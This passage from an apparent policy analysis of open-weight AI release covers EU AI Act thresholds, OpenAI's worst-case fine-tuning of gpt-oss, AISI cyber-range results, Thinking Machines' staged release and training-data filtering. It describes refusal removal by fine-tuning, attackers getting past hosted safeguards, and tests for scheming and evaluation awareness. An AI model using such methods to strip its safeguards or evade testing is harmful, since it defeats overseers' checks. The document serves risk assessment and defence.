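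Both results are rough. The official total includes the computing power used for later fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data. The Commission also treats everything a developer does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so the extra training adds to V3's total.

### Why compute is an imperfect proxy

Two companies can use the same number of operations to train models of very different quality, because one has better data or a better training method. As methods improve, a model below the threshold can do what once took far more computing power. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and the Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary.

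Distillation widens the gap between compute and capability. A company that trains a small model on the outputs of a large one counts the operations used to produce private outputs, but not those used to train the large model. The small model may therefore gain much of the large one's ability with a much lower official total. Providers can also leave out compute used for research that only informs their engineers. Since the Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin, a model reported at 8 × 10²⁴ operations might have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

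Compute is useful for decisions about open weights because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas capability can be tested only once a model exists. With a compute threshold, the developer knows in advance that it will have to assess the risks while the weights are still private.

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, whatever its training compute, if it finds the model as capable or as influential as the leading ones. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include test results, the number of parameters and the number of registered business users. V3 could therefore be designated despite its low compute total if tests showed that it was as capable as the leading models. All the systemic-risk duties apply once the Commission informs the provider, which must then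 wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

Designation works less well once the weights are public. The Commission can make a company restrict or withdraw a hosted model. It can also order the recall of a downloadable model, but people will keep their copies. Counting users is harder too, because nobody has to register to run a model on their own machine. Designation can govern what the developer does later, but it prevents little misuse unless it comes before the release.

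The Commission also expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to change over time, so a provider could argue that an ageing model no longer meets the definition. That is reasonable for abilities that defenders have adapted to, but not for lasting dangers such as useful advice on building a virus.

People who modify a model are mostly outside these rules, so most of the responsibility stays with the original developer. As a rough guide, the Commission treats modifiers as providers only if their changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For V3 that would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of this. The underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore argue that somebody who removed a dangerous model's safeguards had become its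 provider, but an anonymous uploader would be hard to pursue.

### What the Code of Practice asks of developers who publish weights

Most of the detail on managing systemic risk is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. Providers who do not sign the code have to show that they comply in some other way, and can expect more requests for information. Only official technical standards could give providers a legal presumption of compliance, so signing the code does not. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

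Before putting a model on the market, a signatory has to decide which risks it would accept, then assess the model against that standard and send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. It also has to say who is responsible. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the system works. A company publishing weights should therefore be able to name the person who owns that risk and someone else who checks the work.

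The Code allows signatories to publish weights but requires them to take the method of release into account. Their safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, to a degree that suits how they distribute the model. This is hard to achieve with a downloadable model, because nobody knows how to make refusals survive determined fine-tuning. Among other measures, the Code suggests keeping the weights private at first and widening access as evidence comes in.

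Signatories to the Code must protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or delete them, unless the model is less capable than one anyone can already download. This exception follows the reasoning behind marginal risk, because thieves would gain little from stealing the weaker model. One developer's release can therefore lower the security that the Code expects of everyone with a weaker model.

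The Code also lets developers skip the independent external evaluation it normally requires for a given systemic risk if their model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks have already been judged acceptable. To qualify, the new model must not create new ways for that risk to arise, must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests, and must have no known differences that would make it riskier.

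Relying on an earlier model's assessment is sensible when a company releases a smaller version in the same way, but it should not be enough when the method of release changes. Suppose an assessment found a hosted version of Heron acceptable partly because filters blocked requests about weapons, and the company then wants to publish the weights of a slightly weaker version. The download would not include the filters, so the earlier assessment would be of little use in judging the new risk. An open-weight model needs a reference model that was judged safe without service-level safeguards.

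### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, when enforcement began, as Xinhua reported in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

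The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Officials also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Many developers had published only a thin summary of their training data, or none. The exemption for open models covers neither copyright compliance nor the training data summary, so their developers have as much reason as others to worry about such requests.

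The threshold depends heavily on what providers report about themselves. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament call for the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about compute and test results. The exemption makes verification harder for open models just below the threshold, because it waives technical documentation that normally includes the computing power used for training. The Commission can still request this figure, as it can from any provider.

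### The documentation that downstream users lose

A small company building a triage tool for clinics might choose an open model so that patients' records stay on its own machines. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of an ordinary closed model would have to tell the company how to integrate the model, what it is for, and where the training data came from and how it was selected. The provider of an exempt open model does not have to prepare this documentation, so the Act guarantees the company less information about the kind of model it can control most fully.

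The loss is limited because a developer must publish the model's capabilities, limitations and technical requirements to qualify for the exemption. The company mainly loses information about the training data and the right to documentation that the provider keeps up to date. Both could matter a great deal in a clinic. If the model's medical text came mostly from American hospitals, the company would want to know before relying on its advice about European drugs.

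Defenders of the exemption reply that public weights allow independent testing. A company using the model can run it on its own cases as often as it likes, and outside researchers can publish the faults they find. Such testing is better evidence of how a model behaves than a provider's description of one that nobody else can inspect. But testing finds only the faults that people think to look for, and it rarely shows where they came from.

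They also argue that full duties would deter small developers. A university group or a few volunteers may have no lawyer and no income from the model, and they might not publish it if they had to maintain two sets of documents for years. The clinic company would then have neither the documents nor the model. This is a strong argument for reducing small developers' duties, but the exemption depends on the licence, not the developer's size. OpenAI gets the same relief for gpt-oss as a student group would for its model. An exemption based on revenue would protect volunteers without excusing large companies.

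The exemption also gives developers a reason to choose permissive licences, but probably not a strong enough one to sway a large company. Moonshot's restrictive licence for K3 protects its hosting income, which is likely worth far more than the cost of some documentation.

A modest change would require exempt developers to publish a short note on the types and sources of their data and how they filtered it. They already need most of this information for the compulsory summary, so the extra work would be small even for volunteers.

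## OpenAI's gpt-oss and the test of marginal risk

The EU's compute threshold determines which developers have to assess their models for severe risks, but not how to tell whether publishing the weights would increase those risks. The usual approach is to estimate marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds to what already exists. If an open model only repeats what people can find in a library, releasing it adds little danger, however alarming its answers look. OpenAI applied this reasoning in August 2025, when it tried to make its gpt-oss model as dangerous as it could before releasing the weights.

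### Six steps for estimating added risk

Kapoor and colleagues adapted the framework in 2024 from threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* says that an earlier policy brief urged people to judge open models relative to closed ones or older technology. The table applies the framework's six steps to two examples from Kapoor and colleagues' paper.

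| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | Attackers have long had automated search tools, and need only one flaw | Photoshop and face-swapping tools came first; people used one Telegram bot to make over 100,000 images |
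| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, the same search tools, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the software is already widespread |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of criminals succeeding with open models | Documented harm; people with little skill can use a fine-tuned model to depict a chosen person |
| 5. Difficulty of defending | Models help defenders too, and defenders have better access to their own systems | The models run on a phone, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible |
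| 6. Uncertainties | Assumes that defenders keep up and that better models do not greatly favour attackers | Assumes that people will go on misusing models already released, whatever safeguards later ones have |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low in the first case and considerable in the second. A model therefore has a separate marginal risk for each kind of misuse, and a developer that has tested for two kinds knows little about the others.

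A developer's estimate of marginal risk also depends on whether it compares an open release with web search, with closed models, or with offering the same model through an API. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the API would be safe, since users sometimes get past its safeguards.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They added that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk. Supporters and critics of open release can both use this result. Missing evidence favours publishing if critics have to prove that a release is dangerous, and waiting if developers have to prove that it is safe. The framework does not say who should bear the burden of proof. It also does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release,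 or cover dangers that nobody has thought of, as the researchers acknowledge.

The first example is less convincing now. It assumed that better models would leave the balance between attack and defence much as it was, and the experiment in which Z.AI's GLM 5.3 produced cheap attacks on Firefox undermines that assumption, although no criminals were involved. Because the authors stated the assumption, readers can see which part of the conclusion to reconsider.

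Official bodies have since adopted versions of this comparison. The EU's Code of Practice relaxes its security requirements for models weaker than those anyone can already download. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, measures how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability, but does not treat a small gap as enough to justify release. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that publishing a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", and treats the lag as useful mainly because it gives defenders time to prepare.

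AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also assessed Kimi K3 together. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly weaker than the most recent models at the cyber frontier. K3 therefore did not raise the highest level of cyber ability in existence, but this finding does not show how much it added to the ability available in models people could download.

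In one of the developers' own frameworks, Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. But they argue that a comparison on release day can't determine how much harm will follow, because people will fine-tune the model later. They recommend deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

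Developers had usually tested whether the released version of an open model refused dangerous requests. These tests miss the main problem, which is that attackers can change the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, as an attacker might, to find out how dangerous it could become.

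OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The last assumption fits the study's purpose, because a government that could train a comparable model would gain little from gpt-oss.

The researchers fine-tuned the model to remove refusals and to improve its skills in two fields. Rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests brought refusals close to 0% while preserving its general abilities. To improve its skills, the researchers trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI kept both versions private.

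The study used one absolute standard and two relative ones. The absolute standard came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for severe risks. Under the framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The first relative standard was OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what someone might get out of it by evading its safeguards. The second was the best open models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

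The table combines the results with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers a slightly later version of the model.

| Test | Human experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Little-known practical knowledge about biological threats | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for a PhD at the 80th percentile | Between the two expert scores, and about level with o3 |
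| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Median 42% | Below the median expert and o3, slightly above R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% at the 80th percentile | Below this expert score and o3, above the other open models |
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, about level with the other open models |
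| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | | About level with o3 on average, 3 to 5 points above R1 |
| Professional-level capture-the-flag challenges | | 3 points below o3 |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | | 0% without hints, like every model tested |

The version that OpenAI planned to release scored zero on the questions requiring long written answers because it refused to answer them. Once fine-tuned to stop refusing, the model could outscore the experts. Without the fine-tuning, the zero could have been mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

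Fine-tuning improved hacking much less. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

The researchers also estimated what persistence could achieve. They fitted the chance of at least one success in k attempts, as a percentage, to the formula

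pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. By this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for a well-funded attacker searching public code in private, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

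### From the results to the release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and found that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after the fine-tuning. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because another open model already scored at or near the same level on most tests. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release might add a small amount of biological capability. They present their findings as one input to OpenAI's decision to publish, alongside threats and safeguards.

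The first conclusion concerns absolute risk and the second marginal risk. Neither would have been enough alone, because a model below the High threshold could still have been far ahead of every other open model, and being no better than those models would not have made it safe if they were dangerous themselves.

The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its open rivals, most of which also lacked a browser. The tests therefore understate what an attacker could do with Kimi K2 or R1, and probably exaggerate how much gpt-oss added, which makes the second conclusion more credible.

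### What fine-tuning can and cannot reveal

Attacking your own model gives a much better estimate of the danger than testing it as shipped. The result is still a lower bound, because someone else may attack the model more effectively. OpenAI's training data for hacking covered cryptography puzzles well but contained no real, undisclosed software flaws. Someone could also give the model more biology text of the kind that OpenAI filtered out of its original training data.

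A model's performance also depends on the tools it is given. The researchers mostly gave gpt-oss a simple browser or command line, although other work had shown that software that splits a task among several copies of a model can improve results. Outside reviewers asked OpenAI to try stronger tools in all its evaluations. The company tested some in its cyber evaluations but did not rerun everything, because it expected little further gain. It acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent.

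Better tools could help especially here because so many of the model's failures were general. A program that tracks time and sends the model back to abandoned ideas might help without changing the weights.

No benchmark shows how real attackers behave. Most of the biology tests used harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon, and a high score on them does not mean that a novice could complete the whole process in a laboratory. Wallace and colleagues also compare models only by their test scores, though they admit that the ease of running or fine-tuning a model could matter. This omission weakens the case for gpt-oss, which runs on one graphics processor, whereas R1 needs several. A criminal with little money might therefore gain more from gpt-oss than from an equally capable rival, and test scores would not reflect that difference.

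OpenAI also chose the tests, ran most of them and made the decision. The outside reviewers (SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang) saw an early draft and some private details of the methods, and had an hour to question the authors. That is more scrutiny than most open models get, but much less than an independent repeat of the experiment would provide.

### A series of small steps

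Near the end of their paper, Wallace and colleagues warn that relying on marginal risk could allow a series of open releases to reach a dangerous level even if none of them made a clear jump.

Suppose that the best open model scores 50 on a test of hacking ability. A rule lets developers publish weights if their model scores no more than 4% above the best one already available. If each release uses the whole allowance, the score after n releases is

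S(n) = 50 × 1.04ⁿ

| Release | Score | Points above the previous release | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 52.0 | 2.0 | 4% |
| 5th | 60.8 | 2.3 | 22% |
| 10th | 74.0 | 2.8 | 48% |

Every developer has followed the rule, and no step looked large. Evaluators might not have detected the steps, since the margins of error on some of OpenAI's tests were several points wide. At Moonshot's recent pace of one flagship model every three months, one company could make all ten releases in two and a half years, and several companies together could do it much faster.

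When the baseline moves, a developer can also pass the test by waiting. A model that scores 54 fails the rule at first, but passes once another company releases one that scores 52. Something similar happened while OpenAI was assessing gpt-oss. SecureBio found that the fine-tuned version generally did better than R1-0528, then the strongest open model available for comparison. During the assessment, Alibaba and Moonshot released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI found that these matched gpt-oss closely enough that it was not a significant advance. Gpt-oss was no safer than before, but its estimated marginal risk fell because two competitors had released their models first. The estimate would have fallen whether or not those competitors had done comparable tests.

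The score may also be a poor guide to harm. In AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps to take over a company network. Moving from 30 steps to 31 may gain an attacker little, but moving from 31 to 32 completes the attack. A rule that limits each increase in the score would treat both increases the same.

One reply is to add an absolute limit. If nobody may publish a model that scores above 60, the fifth release in the example fails, however little it adds to the fourth. OpenAI's High threshold worked this way for gpt-oss. A second reply is to fix the baseline. If developers must compare every model with the original score of 50 and may exceed it by no more than 10%, the limit is 55 and the third release, at 56.2, fails.

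Defenders of the marginal-risk test have a good argument against absolute limits. Once one company has published a model that scores 65, blocking a second model with the same score protects hardly anyone, and researchers and businesses lose whatever the second model does better. The limit also punishes careful developers for a careless one's release. This argument works if the second model adds nothing, but a version that is cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune could still give the ability to more people.

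A fixed baseline has a different weakness, because defences improve and a comparison with the models of 2025 would eventually count abilities that no longer threaten anyone. The baseline should move when defenders have dealt with a danger, but not just because another company has published a stronger model. Any developer that judges its releases against reference models, as DeepSeek does, faces the same choice about when to move the baseline. Using a slow-moving baseline with an absolute limit is better than using either alone, because the limit catches dangers that build up gradually and the baseline shows how much a particular release adds.

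### The comparison in late 2026

In 2025 it was reassuring that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 at hacking, because o3 was well below OpenAI's High capability threshold. O3 could not break into any of OpenAI's five practice networks unaided, although four were easy.

Closed models have improved greatly since then. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts. The simulated company was small and weakly defended, so AISI then built harder tests.

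The hardest test, called Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

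The models received only a goal and a computer connected to the network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how they formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

These results do not show that either model could break into any well-run company. The network had automated protection but no staff watching for intruders, and one standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small and, unlike most companies' networks, used no cloud services. On the other hand, AISI did not measure what a skilled human could achieve with the models' help, and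 a larger budget might have improved the results further.

OpenAI's own assessment has changed just as much. Its framework has a level above High, called Critical. A model can reach it by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level.

An open model slightly weaker than GPT-6 Astra would not advance the overall frontier, just as gpt-oss did not in 2025, but it could probably break into networks that no earlier open model could. Being weaker than the best closed model was reassuring only while the best closed model was fairly harmless. Tse and colleagues reserve the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the closed frontier. By that measure alone, this slightly weaker model would get less testing than it needs.

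Other open models are now the more informative comparison. In its tests of open models, AISI found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 of 32, then stalled. An open model as strong as Astra would be an enormous advance over GLM-5.2, and even a test of marginal risk alone would flag it.

Safeguards complicate any comparison with closed models. AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards off, which is roughly what someone could get from equivalent downloaded weights, but not what OpenAI's customers get. The right baseline is therefore what attackers can get from a hosted model despite its safeguards. Publishing similar weights would add a great deal of risk if those safeguards work well, and less if attackers routinely get past them, though the hosted model would then be a concern too.

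The comparison should also include price, because an open model that only matches an older closed one can still add risk by making attacks cheaper. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was less capable on these networks, but for attacks it can carry out, a criminal with a fixed budget could make about 70 times as many attempts as with Opus.

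The case for releasing such models also has to account for the benefit to defenders. A small hospital could use an open model to look for weaknesses in its own network without sending the details to anyone, and Kapoor and colleagues expected defenders to benefit from better access to their own systems. But the hospital then has to repair every serious flaw without interrupting care, while an attacker needs only one that it has missed. Early access to strong models helps defenders most if attackers do not get them at the same time.

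It is uncertain how long defenders have. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If the 2026 lag also holds for the Astra models, people will be able to download something comparable in 2027. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps, which began with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

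## Inkling and proposals for staged or tiered release

A developer that is unsure about a model can widen access in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, and publish the weights if it finds nothing alarming. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes that Mira Murati worked at OpenAI at the time. Her company, Thinking Machines Lab, now applies the idea to much stronger models. Other groups want to turn staged release into a system of tiers, in which a model's danger determines who gets which kind of access.

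### Two questions before a release

On 15 July 2026 Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling, a model that takes text, images and sound as input and produces text. It has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). The company, which runs a fine-tuning service called Tinker, says Inkling is a good base for customisation but acknowledges that it is not the strongest model available. A smaller version, Inkling-Small, followed on 30 July. Axios reported that the company was holding back the smaller model's weights until it had finished testing.

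Thinking Machines Lab explained its reasoning a day later in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). It believes that people who do a job know best what AI should do in it, and that without strong open models, only a few laboratories would know how to train and run AI. But it asks whether society would be safer if everyone had superhuman hacking skills, and admits it does not know whether attackers or defenders would gain more. It therefore asks two questions before a release.

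The first question is whether the model is safe. Testers should find out which harmful tasks it can complete, how easily people can obtain it, and what happens when somebody removes its guardrails.

The second is whether the people and organisations that would have to cope with misuse are ready. Thinking Machines describes readiness as layers of defence. In one, organisations patch their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and in another, researchers develop ways for AI models to strengthen defences at scale. Readiness can change while the weights stay the same, so a model too dangerous to publish this year may be acceptable later.

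Thinking Machines acknowledges that defenders prepare by working with capable models, but that every expansion of access also lets in people who might misuse them. Its solution is to widen access in stages, using monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and early access for vetted defenders. At each stage the company chooses "the most open option the evidence supports" and uses what it learns to guide the next release.

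The second question is much harder to answer than the first, because a laboratory can test a model but no benchmark measures whether hospitals are patching their systems fast enough. A company can therefore nearly always call the ecosystem ready or unready, depending on whether it wants to publish. Developers could make the question more useful by naming conditions in advance, such as a minimum share of DNA suppliers that screen their orders for dangerous sequences.

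### How the company tested Inkling

Neither Inkling model was at the frontier, so Thinking Machines mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that posed by existing open models. It considered this question important but not sufficient, and also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, ease of customisation or accessibility would make a harmful ability easier to use.

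The company's own tests had three parts. The first tested what the model knew about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and hacking, and whether it could use that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered a broad range of misuse, including harmful actions by a model using tools. The third paired harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound.

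Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model responded to vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in CBRN and cybersecurity. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could detect when it was being tested. Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case abilities, much as Wallace and colleagues had done for gpt-oss.

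In all three parts of Thinking Machines Lab's internal testing, the Inkling models performed in line with other open-weight models. The company concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk, and released them. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that the model sometimes complies with harmful requests that are indirect or phrased as role-play, and advises businesses to add their own filters.

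The card also gives scores on FORTRESS, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests but answer harmless ones. The table also includes Inkling-Small's scores, from Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). Higher is better in both columns.

| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Inkling-Small | 71.6% | 96.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.3% | 90.0% |
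| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0% | 55.1% |

Inkling does well here for an open model, but this result covers only the model as shipped. The more important tests used versions with refusals suppressed, and the card omits both their scores and how large a difference the company would have counted as material. Willison welcomed the permissive licence but criticised the documentation, including the account of the training data, as unusually short.

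Inkling-Small is a good test of the company's promise to consider accessibility. In compressed form it runs on a single Nvidia B300 chip, whereas Inkling needs four. Yet it scores 40 to Inkling's 41 on Artificial Analysis's index and beats the larger model on several coding tests. A criminal with little money would gain more from the smaller model. But DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which is almost the same size as Inkling-Small and has the same index score, was already available. That supports the company's conclusion as far as general ability goes, though a general index is weak evidence of a model's ability in biology.

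European law might treat Inkling more strictly than the company's own test does. Thinking Machines trained it on 45 trillion tokens, so the usual estimate of its training compute is

C ≈ 6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

Inkling's estimated training compute is just above the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but the estimate is too rough to be sure. If it is right, the Act presumes that Inkling poses systemic risk, and the company would have to give the EU a risk assessment even if the model added no risk beyond that of existing models.

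### Staging the next model, and the problem of rivals

Thinking Machines applied the staged approach to its next model, Inkling 2 Small. From 5 November 2026 customers could use and fine-tune it on Tinker, but could not download the weights or their own fine-tuned versions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) said the company intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside organisations finished testing the model.

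Testers can report a serious fault within a week, but defenders can hardly learn much in that time. Announcing a date before the tests are finished also puts pressure on everyone to find nothing wrong. Thinking Machines would reply that AI improves so fast that models become obsolete before slow stages can teach anyone much about them. That is a reason to keep stages short, but giving paying customers access for a week does little to answer the question about the ecosystem.

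Staged release also works badly if rivals publish first. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the day before Inkling 2 Small appeared. On 69 tasks in speeding up code for graphics chips, K3.1 Pro solved 60.5 on average and Inkling 2 Small solved 54.25. At least for this kind of work, holding back Inkling 2 Small would not have protected anyone from the more capable K3.1 Pro, which was already public.

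The problem gets worse with more developers. Suppose four companies reach the same dangerous ability in the same month, and plan to wait zero, two, four and six months before publishing. Defenders get no time to prepare because one company publishes immediately, and the three that wait lose customers to it. Critics of staging can fairly say that it puts cautious companies at a disadvantage without making anyone safer.

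Staged release is still useful for a developer whose model leads other open models in a dangerous skill, because nobody else can publish an equivalent yet. It can also reveal faults specific to one model, regardless of what rivals release. The approach is not limited to American or mainly closed developers. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access and opened an API. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

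GLM-5.3 produced the cheap Firefox exploits two months later. Z.AI's partners may have missed this ability, or found it and considered it acceptable. Either way, a model can pass through every stage and still be useful to attackers.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

A developer would not need to delay releasing a model if it could remove the model's dangerous abilities and keep the rest. Thinking Machines is interested in doing this by selecting the training data or changing the model after training, but calls it an open research question. The approach is appealing for open-weight models because fine-tuning can undo refusals but can draw much less out of a model that never learned how to grow a dangerous virus.

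The best controlled study is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on all the data and others on data from which a weak or strong filter had removed biology text that could help people cause harm. They then tested the models on biology questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. The filtered models scored close to chance but kept their general abilities, including most of their ordinary biology knowledge.

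The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The filtered models still resisted the attack after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, roughly the length of 2,000 books. By comparison, Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone leading methods of making a finished model forget something. Because *Deep Ignorance* compared models that differed in their training data, the filtering probably explains the resistance.

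A more precise method removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a history of a hospital might lose only its medical passages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested this with medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. In medicine, the largest filtered model performed like an unfiltered one trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power.

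Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro was less encouraging. Constantin reported that removing cyberattack material from the training data cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of what would have been a 57.5-point improvement.

There are two likely reasons for the difference. First, K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, so if K3's training data included material on hacking, filtering the later data could not remove what K3 had already learned. Second, hacking depends heavily on programming, which Moonshot wanted the model to be good at. A filter can detect specialised knowledge such as a recipe for growing a virus, but finding mistakes in code is a general skill that a model can learn from millions of harmless examples.

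*Deep Ignorance* found that its filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. A company that hosts a model can restrict its tools, but nobody can stop the owner of a downloaded copy from connecting it to a folder of virology papers. An attacker with more data and computing power than the researchers used might also train the knowledge back in.

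Very capable models might also work out what the filter removed. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, one reader replied to O'Brien that a model with a good grasp of chemistry and biology should easily arrive at the idea of explosives or biological weapons. A working procedure requires much more than the idea, and the token-level results suggest that filtering does not become less effective as models grow, at least up to the sizes tested. But neither study trained a model near the frontier. O'Brien also finds the positive results hard to reconcile with negative ones from OpenAI, and wants more public research on how filtering works in larger models.

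Outsiders can hardly judge how commercial models' data is filtered. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the 2025 experiment, noted that some developers said they filtered data for safety but none described their methods. Inkling's model card says only that data processing may include filtering "to advance safety or other objectives". A developer should not have to publish the deleted files, but it could report how well the model does on dangerous tasks after fine-tuning and with a search tool attached. Outsiders would learn more from those results than from a general description of the filter.

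### Two proposals for tiers

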